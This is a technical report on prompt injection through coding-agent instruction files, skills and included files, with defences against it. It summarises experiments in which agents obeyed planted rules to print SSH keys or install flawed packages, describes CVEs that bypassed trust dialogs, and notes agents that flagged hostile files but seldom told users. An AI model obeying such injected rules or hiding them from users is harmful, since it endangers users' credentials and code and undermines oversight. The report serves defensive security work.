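Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, planted three harmful rules in the workspace of an invented user. The first, in an instruction file that loads automatically, was to add code that prints the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. The second was to use an old version of a package with known security flaws, and the third was to recommend a particular credit card. These two were in files that the instruction file merely told the agent to read. The researchers ran Claude Code with the two Claude models and Codex with the two GPT models, ten times for each rule.

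| Model | Added code that prints the key | Installed the flawed package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never added the code that prints the key, but they installed the flawed package in most runs, probably because a fixed package version looks like any other project rule. The package rule reached the model through a tool, so its text should have had no authority of its own. But the instruction file had told the agent to consult the document containing the rule, and that seems to have been enough for the model to follow it. Each rule was in a different file, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from the file and how much from the request.

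GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package because it left the installation to the user, not because it was cautious. It treated the rule as legitimate and in one case even copied it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

*SkillJect* fits the same pattern: *SkillJect* (2026) reports that plainly malicious lines in skills never succeeded in Claude Code, while disguised ones sometimes did.

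Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, wrote instruction files that presented the removal of safety checks as good C and C++ engineering. They gave 36 programming tasks to Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and to OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and tested whether a known crashing input still broke the finished code. The share of secure results changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Security differed in 30 of 204 comparisons of the same task with and without such a file, and the code written with the file was less secure in 15 of them.

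This is only mildly reassuring, because each agent did each task once per version of the file and a shift of fewer than six tasks could be chance. The agents' comments about the file were a poor guide to whether their code was secure. In 18 sessions, OpenCode's models called the file an attack in their reasoning, but three of those sessions still produced insecure code where the code written without the file was secure. Only four of the 18 final messages to the user mentioned the file. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages, which at least gives a reviewer something to check.

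### Resistance to web pages doesn't carry over

A model that ignores harmful text on a web page may still obey it in an instruction file. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 cases for each location and counted an attack as successful if the files or application records afterwards showed the harmful result.

| Location of the harmful text | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
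|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | 63.3% | 13.3% |
| installed skill | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| web page, email or ordinary file | 23.3% | 16.7% |

Codex was nearly three times as likely to act on harmful text in AGENTS.md as on text it came across during the task. Attacks on Claude Code succeeded about as often through the instruction file (four times) as through a web page (five times). Claude Code may have seemed resistant partly because it did less overall, since it completed only 36.7% of the users' own tasks in the CLAUDE.md cases, while Codex completed 76.7%.

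These rates come from deliberately hard cases, since Li, Hu and colleagues kept only attacks that had already worked on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark that puts harmful text in tool results, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 both failed at most 1% of the time. A reader who relied on the AgentDojo results alone would badly underestimate the risk from an included file.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that models resisted all 140 hand-written attacks in a browser but often followed harmful skills. The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. In a test with 1,070 poisoned skills, *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports bypass rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 13.5% in Claude Code and 22.0% in OpenHands, which relies entirely on the model's own training.

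Newer models do well against attacks that people have tried in practice. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collects 43 real injections from GitHub and replays each against five models from 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out the injected instruction, while the small, fast GPT-5.6 Luna did so eight times (19%). However, Sonnet returned no answer in 16 of its runs and Opus in 22, so their zeros rest on fewer tests. Most of the successful attacks were against agents that sort incoming bug reports, a job for which developers tend to choose small models. The attacks were also simpler than those in the benchmarks. A team can't infer from results on hidden GitHub text how the same model treats the team's CLAUDE.md.

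### How reliably agents follow ordinary rules

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions to see how often an agent follows a trivial rule. The rule, placed in CLAUDE.md, was to start every new or changed function with a fixed comment. None of 1,669 functions had the comment when the rule was absent, but with the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 60% to 68% of functions in the main comparisons.

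Neither the length of CLAUDE.md, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the position of the rule made a detectable difference. When CLAUDE.md used an include directive to load an AGENTS.md with more information about the project, compliance was 68.2%, compared with 67.7% without it. In other sessions, the included file directly contradicted the rule by forbidding comments inside functions. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. An included file doesn't automatically override its parent, at least for a small matter of style. The tests of position and of the number of files could have missed effects of up to about six percentage points.

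The task affected compliance much more. Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule for 84.4% of functions when it built a new button and for 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, though not steadily.

A rule such as "never commit to the main branch" is weak protection if it exists only as text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists complaints from users whose agents made commits despite such a rule in CLAUDE.md. Agents may also fail to follow an attacker's instructions, but an attacker may need only one success, whereas the maintainers need their rule to work every time.

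### Outdated files override the code

An included file can do damage without any attacker if nobody has updated it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company repositories never changed after the first commit. In 23.0% of 356 public repositories, the instruction files referred to code that no longer existed.

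Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for print while every module used logging. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. Each feature required four or five choices between the two conventions, and the agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of those choices.

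Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. It rewrote working code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

One sentence in the user's own global instruction file largely solved this. It told the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it, and to list each disagreement in its final reply. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and the tests passed in all 160 runs.

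The remedy works only if the existing code is right. If a team has just adopted a new convention and written it into CLAUDE.md, the sentence would make agents keep following the old one. It also does little against hostile text. If the charts publisher's notes included an instruction to upload a file, nothing in the existing code would conflict with it.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to message roles. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as a tool result, which models learn to rank lower. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same outdated text as a tool result, so other explanations remain possible. For example, the agents may assume that a written rule reflects what the team wants and that the code hasn't been updated to match.

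### Why instruction filters don't fit

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions in places that should contain only data. An email that tells the agent to forward the user's password is suspicious because emails shouldn't contain instructions for the agent. Looking for instructions doesn't work for an instruction file or a skill, as Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko pointed out in 2025, because every line is supposed to be an instruction.

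A useful check has to establish whether this author may ask for this action. The answer depends on both, as some requests in the charts project show:

| Request in an included file | From the maintainers | From the charts publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Use version 3 of the chart functions | allow | allow |
| Install a particular version of a package | allow | ask the user |
| Skip the security tests before a commit | ask the user | refuse |
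| Print a private key | refuse | refuse |

A filter can handle the last row using only the text. The two middle rows also require information about who wrote the file and what the user permits that person to decide, and harnesses mostly don't record either. Keyword matching wouldn't help much, because Santos de Moura and colleagues deliberately avoided words such as "security" and "attack" in their files, which read like ordinary engineering advice.

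Language models that review skills are better at recognising harm than at recognising what the user has permitted. In *Skill-Inject*, such reviewers approved 88–99% of clean skills and rejected most of the harmful ones, but many also rejected skills whose unusual step the user's policy explicitly allowed. Rule-based scanners do worse on this kind of attack. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a benchmark in which they caught 21–35% of such attacks.

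Removing hidden text is relatively easy because the harness doesn't have to judge what the text means. When *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* repeats its tests with all HTML comments removed, no model complies with any of the 43 injections. But this filter also removes legitimate comments meant for agents, and it leaves visible harmful text in place.

### What training on message roles can do

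Developers can train a model to rank message roles by giving it conversations in which messages conflict, such as a tool result that contradicts the system message, and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranking one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini this way in *IH-Challenge*, raising its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a separate evaluation, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and the model became more helpful.

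This training should help if the agent opens the charts publisher's notes with a tool. It helps much less if docs/style.md includes the notes, because the harness has already given them the user or system role. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that a model can follow its ranking perfectly and still act on text that should never have been ranked so high. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) places the error in the step where the harness builds the context, before the model makes any decision.

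Suppose the notes ask the agent to skip the security tests. If the maintainers' CLAUDE.md requires those tests, the two instructions have the same role, so the ranking doesn't determine which one the model should follow. A rule in the system prompt would outrank the notes in Claude Code, but not in Qwen Code, where the notes are also in the system role. If there is no rule about the tests, nothing conflicts with the notes, and a well-trained model would be expected to comply. If Xu and Wu are right about the cause, better training on roles could even strengthen the effect of an outdated or hostile file.

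Models also follow the priority order better for some pairs of roles than for others. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 37 model variants in which strong obedience to the system over the user didn't predict resistance to conflicting instructions in tool results. It also describes a study in which models partly judged a text's role by its style, and attacks that put forged reasoning in user messages and tool results succeeded 60% of the time.

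Much therefore depends on whether the model recognises a request in included text as harmful. Users can add their own security rules, but the evidence that these help is weak. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4 on projects with malicious code in their setup or test files. With added security rules, Codex warned the user more often, but successful attacks didn't fall significantly, often because the warning came after the code had run.

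### A low rate over many sessions

A harness loads an included file again in every session, so even a small chance of success adds up. If each session independently has a chance p of a successful attack, the chance of at least one success in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1% per session, the chance of at least one success in 100 sessions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1%, it is about 10%. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate would have to be no more than about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 sessions.

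Few experiments are large enough to show such a low rate. Opus 4.7 never printed the key in its ten runs, but a model that fails 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. The corresponding failure rate is 7% for 43 runs and 13% for the 21 in which Opus 5.5 gave an answer. Supporting a rate of 0.05% with the same confidence would take almost 6,000 runs without a failure.

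The formula can also exaggerate the risk, because sessions with the same text and model aren't fully independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every harmful text works once in 100 sessions, or that one text in 100 always works and the others never do. In the second case, further sessions add no risk. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tried each plainly harmful instruction at five positions in the skill and counted how many worked at least once. The last column shows the result expected if the attempts were independent.

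| Model | Success in a single run | At least one success in five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% | 96% |

The two measured columns use different instruction sets and judges, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a model that resists a text once will often resist it again. An attacker can get around this by changing the text between sessions, which is easy if they control an included file that updates with each release.

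The agent's earlier actions can also change the success rate. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the attack on the SSH key in a later session, Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 60% to 100%, apparently because the project already contained code that printed the key, which made one more copy look normal. Opus 4.7 refused in both sessions but left the harmful rule in the file every time. If the user switched to a cheaper model, that model would load the same rule.

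## What approval covers, and what happens when a file changes

A harness can ask for the user's approval before it loads anything from a project, which makes safety depend less on how the model reacts to the text. Coding agents ask for two kinds of approval. Workspace trust covers a whole folder, and Claude Code's dialog for external includes covers particular files outside that folder. Users normally answer both prompts when they first open a project, but the files keep changing afterward.

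### Trusting a folder

If the user has turned on the folder trust feature, Gemini CLI asks the first time it starts in a folder whether to trust that folder, trust its parent or refuse. According to Google's documentation from August 2026, the CLI saves the answer in the user's home directory and doesn't ask again for that folder. Before the user answers, it scans the folder and lists any custom commands, tool servers, hooks, skills and changed settings. It also warns about dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox.

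IBM's *Workspace trust* (undated) describes a similar dialog in the company's agent, Bob. The table compares what stays off in the two tools after the user refuses.

| Feature | Gemini CLI | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings | off | off |
| Automatic approval of tools | off | off |
| Tool servers | off | off |
| Project's .env files | off | not listed |
| Custom commands | off, including the user's own | not listed |
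| Installing, updating or removing extensions | off | not listed |
| Loading files from directories named in local settings | off | not listed |
| Project's skills, subagents and modes | not listed | off |
| Instruction files such as AGENTS.md | not listed | off |

The last row matters most for include directives. Google's list omits the project's GEMINI.md, so that file and everything it includes may still be in the model's context after a user refuses trust. Bob doesn't read a project's instruction files until the user trusts the folder. VS Code goes further and doesn't run agents at all in an untrusted workspace, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*.

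Anthropic says Claude Code waits until the user trusts a project's folder before it applies rules that allow commands, grants access to extra directories or applies most environment settings. Rules that forbid a command or require a prompt apply immediately. This difference seems right, because an extra restriction from a stranger may be a nuisance but is rarely dangerous.

Trusting a parent folder such as ~/projects is convenient for someone who keeps all their work there, but it also extends trust to any repository they later download into it. Crosley, a blogger who analysed flaws in Claude Code's trust dialog, advises against trusting such broad folders.

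### Approving external includes

The first time Claude Code finds an external include in a project, it shows a dialog that lists the files. The dialog also lists linked rule files from outside the working directory, but not includes in the user's global files. According to Anthropic, if the user declines, the includes stay off and the dialog doesn't appear again.

In the invented charts project, the dialog would list just one of the four files:

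| File | Author | In the trusted folder | In the external-include dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | the maintainers | yes | no |
| docs/style.md | an outside contributor | yes | no |
| vendor/charts/NOTES.md | the charts publisher | yes | no |
| ~/team/review.md | the user | no | yes |

The dialog uses a file's location as a substitute for its author, so the user has to approve their own checklist but not the publisher's notes. This works fairly well against leaks, because a directive that names a private file in the home directory would appear in the list, but it doesn't protect against hostile text inside the project.

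Claude Code has a better clue to authorship for a user's personal project settings, which is whether Git tracks the file that holds them, .claude/settings.local.json. The permissions in that file apply without workspace trust unless Git tracks it, since a tracked file may have come with the repository. A harness could also use Git to identify included files that someone else last changed, although copied libraries would remain a problem.

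### Consent has to come first

An approval dialog doesn't protect the user if the project's files take effect before the user answers. Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, found two such flaws in Claude Code and describe them in *Caught in the Hook* (2026).

Claude Code was supposed to get the user's approval before starting a project's tool servers, but the project's own settings could approve them in advance. When the researchers opened a test project, their harmless command ran while the trust dialog was still unanswered. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10 and lists version 1.0.111 as the fix.

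The other flaw involved the redirected model requests discussed earlier with environment files. Claude Code sent several requests before the user answered the dialog, each containing the user's API key, the credential used to identify and bill the account. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists version 2.0.65 as the fix and gives a severity of 5.3. That score looks low because Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could also give access to files that colleagues had uploaded to the same workspace.

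Check Point also reported a problem with the dialog's wording. The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", so the researchers expected another prompt before a project's hook ran, but the hook ran as soon as they accepted. Anthropic introduced a clearer warning in August 2025. But Adversa AI, a security company, reports that Claude Code 2.1 replaced the dialog with a general safety check that doesn't mention tool servers.

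Crosley describes two further ways around Claude Code's trust dialog, which Anthropic disclosed within 37 days in 2026. In one, the harness read the project's settings before deciding whether the folder was trusted. Version 2.1.53 reversed the order. Crosley's general rule is that a harness should not interpret anything in a folder until the user has trusted its path.

Taken literally, that rule would prevent the dialog from listing a project's includes, because the harness has to read CLAUDE.md to find them. A workable version would let the harness read the text and display the paths without acting on them. For instance, it shouldn't look up a network path at that point.

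### When nobody is there to answer

In headless mode, such as in an automated code review, no one can answer a dialog. Gemini CLI used to handle this by trusting the folder automatically. If the charts project had run the CLI on every pull request, an outside contributor could have added configuration to their proposed change, and the CLI would have loaded it before any maintainer reviewed it.

Google published an advisory about this on 24 April 2026, and OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces it in *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0 because environment settings in the project's .gemini folder could cause code to run. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to Novee, a security company that helped find the flaw, the commands ran on the host before the agent's sandbox had started. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the flaw as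 CVE-2026-12537.

Since version 0.39.1, headless runs need explicit trust before they load a project's configuration. The same version fixes a flaw in the --yolo option, which approves tool calls automatically. With this option, the CLI ignored the details of the user's list of permitted commands, so a rule permitting only the harmless command echo in effect permitted every command.

Google advises maintainers of existing workflows to set an environment variable that trusts the folder. If people other than trusted collaborators can supply a workflow's input, Google advises hardening the workflow first. The variable therefore gives no protection in either case. Its name is GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE in the advisory but GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE in Google's documentation, so maintainers should test which one their version accepts. Workflows that specify an older version of the CLI don't receive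 the fix until someone updates them.

Claude Code's -p option, which starts a headless run, disables the trust check, according to Anthropic's documentation from August 2026. Linked rule files still need approval, which Claude Code requests only in interactive sessions. According to Ford, caliban blocks all external includes in unattended runs unless the operator sets a variable that approves them. This default is safer because a missing style guide usually does less damage than an unapproved one.

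For code review, a workflow could load its instruction files from the main branch, which the maintainers have already accepted, and give the agent the pull request only as material to review. A contributor's change to docs/style.md would then not be treated as instructions until someone merged it.

### An approval can outlive what the user approved

In 2025, Cursor asked users to approve each tool server that a project defined, but it tied the approval only to the server's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, approved a server with a harmless command and then changed the command but not the name. The next time they opened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking for approval again. Cursor warned in an advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that someone could make such a change through a shared GitHub repository.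 The flaw had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 with a fix on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues found that any edit to a server's configuration, even an added space, now brings up the approval dialog again.

A harness can attach a decision to a folder, a path, a name or the exact content:

| The decision applies to | Example | What can change without a new question |
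|---|---|---|
| a folder | workspace trust in Gemini CLI and Claude Code | every file in the folder |
| a path | an approval for ~/team/review.md alone | the text of that file |
| a name | Cursor's tool servers before version 1.3 | the command behind the name |
| exact content | hook definitions in Codex since version 0.129.0 | files that the content refers to |

Approval tied to exact content can still miss some changes. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that Codex computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each hook definition outside centrally managed configuration. If the definition changes, Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it. But the hash doesn't cover the script the definition starts, so someone can rewrite the script without triggering a review.

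Instruction files have the same weakness. CLAUDE.md contains only the path of docs/style.md, not the text loaded through it, so if a harness hashed only CLAUDE.md, the charts publisher could rewrite the notes without changing the hash.

### Which tools ask again

None of the four tools below documents a new question after someone edits an approved instruction file.

| Tool and date of source | Someone adds an include | Someone edits an included file |
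|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, autumn 2026 | asks only about the first external includes in a project | no question documented |
| Gemini CLI, August 2026 | no question documented; project files can include only files inside the project | no question documented |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | no question documented | no question documented |
| caliban, May 2026 | asks about a new external include | no question documented |

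Anthropic says Claude Code asks for approval of external files once per project. After a user approves ~/team/review.md, a contributor could therefore add a directive that loads another file from the user's home directory without a dialog. The documentation doesn't explicitly describe this case, so a cautious team would test it with a harmless file. Asking for approval of each path separately, as caliban appears to do, would avoid the problem.

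A change can also take effect during a session. When someone edits the main AGENTS.md, OpenCode adds the new text before the next request to the model. According to OpenCode's documentation, connected programs can see which source changed but not its new contents. Claude Code also reloads its settings files during a session, including hooks and permissions, so downloading a colleague's changes can alter both while the agent is working.

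In February 2026, the security company Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that a folder stays trusted after its configuration changes. All three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Anthropic argued that a user who trusts a workspace also trusts its future contents, and that teams have code review to check changes. OpenAI added that repeated questions could wear users out.

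The companies have a point, because developers already run updated code from the same repository without a new dialog, and a malicious commit could just as well be in the project's tests. But a user may read or test that code before running it, whereas an agent can load changed configuration as soon as it starts. Mindgard also objects that the trust dialog shows the current files without indicating that approval also covers changes by future contributors. A clearer dialog would fix that, but an agent could still load changed configuration before the user has reviewed it.

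### Hashing the include tree

Mindgard proposes hashing a project's configuration, together with any files it refers to, and asking again when a hash changes. The same method works for instruction files if the harness covers the whole include tree. For n files with paths p₁ to pₙ and contents c₁ to cₙ, the harness computes

hᵢ = H(cᵢ)

R = H(p₁, h₁, p₂, h₂, …, pₙ, hₙ)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. It is practically impossible to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so R changes if anyone edits, adds, removes or moves a file. At each launch, the harness compares R with the stored value:

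```
CHECK(start, record):
    files = read every file in the include tree of start
    for each file in files:
        file.hash = SHA256(file.bytes), or "missing"
    R = SHA256(all paths and hashes, in a fixed format)
    if R differs from record.R:
        show the user which files changed, and how
        if the user refuses:
            return the last approved copies, or nothing
        record = R, all paths and hashes, and copies of the files
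    return files
```

Suppose the charts publisher releases a new version of the notes. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, the record would look like this:

| File | Hash at approval | Hash today |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | 3f8a | 3f8a |
| docs/style.md | 91c2 | 91c2 |
| vendor/charts/NOTES.md | b70e | 4d15 |
| ~/team/review.md | e6a9 | e6a9 |
| Combined hash R | 58d1 | c204 |

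The harness uses the combined hash to decide when to ask the user for approval, and the separate hashes to find which text to display. The user then sees the new sentence in the notes, even though the path and directive have not changed. Mindgard suggests also showing who committed the change, which would help users decide how closely to read it.

The harness should record missing files, because a directive may name a file that someone creates later. It should send the model the same bytes it hashed instead of reading the file again. It must keep the record where neither the project nor the agent can change it. Otherwise, a pull request could change the notes and the stored hash together.

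The harness needs to check files in subdirectories when it loads them. It could hash them all at the start instead, but a large repository might have hundreds, most of which the agent never opens. If the harness reads the files from disk again after compaction, it has to repeat the check.

The hash shows only that a file has not changed since the user approved it. If the notes were already hostile then, the harness will keep loading them without a warning. The check also does not cover documents that the model opens itself to follow directions in an instruction file.

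### Pinning a web address

For a web address in OpenCode's instruction list, the harness could fetch the page and compare its hash with the stored one. If the hashes differ, it could keep using the approved copy until the user accepts the new text. The user would see exactly what the server sent to the agent.

Asking for approval again whenever a file changes works best for plain text files. A web page with a date or a visitor counter would trigger a question almost every time it was loaded, and the user would soon stop reading the questions. For text in a public Git repository, an address that names a particular commit is better, because the text at that address doesn't change.

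A page that the model opens with its own tools needs the same treatment but wouldn't be part of the include tree. The Air Security skill had the model open such a page, so hashing the skill's files wouldn't have revealed the change to the company's page.

caliban refuses web addresses altogether, which keeps its includes to a fixed set of local paths. Ford would reconsider if a real project needed them and names signed lists or a lockfile as possible safeguards. A lockfile records the exact version of everything a project depends on, so it could hold the hash of each page. Team members would then all load the same text, and an update would show up as a change to the lockfile in a pull request.

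### Would people read the question?

A new prompt is useful only if people pay attention to it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because the environment was artificial and they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace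 most prompts with an automatic check.

Permission prompts can appear hundreds of times a day. Questions about changed instruction files should be much rarer, since most of the configuration files in the company repositories Xu and Wu studied never changed after the first commit. A developer with ten projects whose include trees each change once a month would see ten extra questions a month. OpenAI's concern about tiring users seems weak at that rate, although a busy project with many included files could produce many more questions.

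People also seem to read some dialogs more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They may often do so because they want a different design rather than because they noticed a danger, but they must at least have looked at the plan. A short display of the sentences that changed in a file is more like a plan than a shell command, so users may read it more carefully too.

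Even inattentive users can help each other. If each member of a team independently has a 13.6% chance of noticing a hostile change, the chance that at least one of k people notices is

1 − 0.864ᵏ

The chance that at least one person notices the change is about 52% for five people and 95% for twenty. The real figures are probably lower, because team members see the same innocent-looking sentence and may all miss it. Anyone who does notice still has to warn the others, some of whom may already have approved the change.

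The harness could ask fewer questions by combining all changes since the last session into one dialog and skipping edits that the user made by hand. It shouldn't skip the agent's edits, because the agent may have copied hostile text from a web page. Asking too often annoys users and may lead them to turn prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

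The question is still needed when review is automatic. Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most plans since August 2026, uses a separate model to judge the agent's actions. In the August experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

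The judging model in that earlier version saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, so that hostile text in a file or web page couldn't influence it. Included text reaches Claude in a user message, and the article doesn't explain whether the judging model sees that message too. If it does, it could mistake a sentence in the publisher's notes for the user's permission. A separate scan checks tool results for injections, but a file the harness includes at launch isn't a tool result.

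### Required review and central settings

Reviewing changes before merging protects the whole team. Donenfeld and Vanunu recommend checking changes to configuration as carefully as changes to source code. GitHub lets maintainers require a named person's approval for changes to particular paths.

For include directives, that list of paths has to cover every file in the include tree. A rule that covers only CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md would miss docs/style.md and the charts notes. An automatic check could rebuild the tree for each pull request and require a maintainer's approval if any file in it had changed. Changes to the file that defines the review rule also need a maintainer's approval.

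Reviewers make mistakes too. Mindgard gives the example of a single changed word in a configuration file, in a pull request with forty files. A reviewer may not know that the word decides which program the agent starts. A sentence in a library's notes is at least as easy to miss. The repository's review rules don't cover ~/team/review.md, since it isn't part of the project.

Companies can also set rules centrally through Claude Code's managed settings, which an administrator installs or distributes and which override user and project settings. Anthropic explains that administrators can use them to block the mode that skips permission prompts. Claude Code combines the administrator's list of permitted commands with the lists from users and projects, unless the administrator turns on a separate setting so that only the administrator's list counts.

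An organisation can also give every user of a computer the same CLAUDE.md, which individual users can't exclude by path. The file provides guidance but doesn't enforce anything, and a user who turns off CLAUDE.md loading for a session won't load it either. Anthropic recommends managed settings for rules that must be enforced.

The strictest option is to have Claude Code read only the organisation's managed instructions. Administrators can set this centrally, and a project's settings file can't change it. The setting should keep the charts project's entire include tree out of the context at launch, but the agent would lose the maintainers' notes on building and testing the code. That may suit a company that mostly opens unfamiliar repositories. Requiring review and asking about changed files would keep much more of the benefit for a team working on its own project.

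## What sandboxing and restricted permissions contain

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, because the operating system blocks certain file access and network connections whatever the model outputs. It doesn't keep hostile text out of the context, so if the charts publisher's notes contain a harmful instruction, the model may still follow it.

Sandboxing is a useful backstop for controls that depend on judgement. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. The model that evaluates actions in Claude Code's auto mode receives the content of CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic, so hostile text there could mislead it too.

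### Reading and writing files

As of late 2026, Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. Anthropic says that when the sandbox is on, shell commands and the programs they start can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Broad read access suits builds, which need compilers and libraries from all over the disk, but users have to block access to their private folders themselves. One way is to deny reads of the whole home directory and then allow reads of the project directory.

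Codex has three common modes, according to OpenAI. In read-only mode, the agent can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can edit the project and run routine commands there. Danger-full-access mode removes the limits. Users can also write finer rules, as in an example from OpenAI's *Permissions* that lets the agent write to the project but denies it access to every file whose name ends in .env.

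Write limits protect the rest of the computer much better than they protect the project. A misled agent could add a line to the charts project's build script that would run without any sandbox the next time the user built the project in an ordinary terminal. Anthropic notes that containers and virtual machines have the same weakness if the agent can write to the project folder. Users should therefore read the agent's changes before running the code elsewhere.

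### Running programs and reaching the network

Claude Code's sandbox lets most programs run but restricts what they can reach. Commands can still run outside it in several ways, mainly because some tools don't work inside. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside. A rule that already allows the command also approves this second attempt, so the user may see no prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable` to true.

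A project's settings can also list commands to run outside the sandbox. These commands still go through the permission rules, but an allow rule can approve them without a prompt. Anthropic describes the list as a convenience, not a security boundary. Administrators can make Claude Code ignore a project's entries, which seems wise for a company whose staff often open unfamiliar repositories.

The sandbox sends network connections through a proxy, a program that checks each destination against a list of permitted hosts. The list starts empty, and by default Claude Code asks about each new host or, in auto mode, has the judging model review it. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code permits unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list. OpenAI says Codex keeps network access off by default in workspace-write mode. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits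 expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

A list of permitted hosts can still let data out if one of its entries is too broad. If the list includes github.com, a misled agent may be able to post a stolen file on GitHub. The proxy also relies on the host name that the program supplies and normally doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so the program may be able to name a permitted host and reach another one.

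Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. An agent can send out any file it can read if its network access isn't limited, and without file limits it can change something outside the sandbox that has network access, such as a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

### Credentials

Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name each file or environment variable. They can hide it from sandboxed commands completely or mask it. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to permitted hosts. On a Mac, masking works this way for environment variables, but commands can't read a masked file at all.

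Masking makes a credential hard to steal, but a misled agent can still use it. If the charts project's GitHub token can delete branches, a command with the placeholder can delete them too, because GitHub receives the real token. The token's permissions should therefore be as narrow as the task allows. For example, OpenAI recommends giving environments that connect to its agent service a key that authorises only the connection.

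None of these measures stops the harness from sending an included password file to the company that runs the model.

### Rules for tools may not cover the harness

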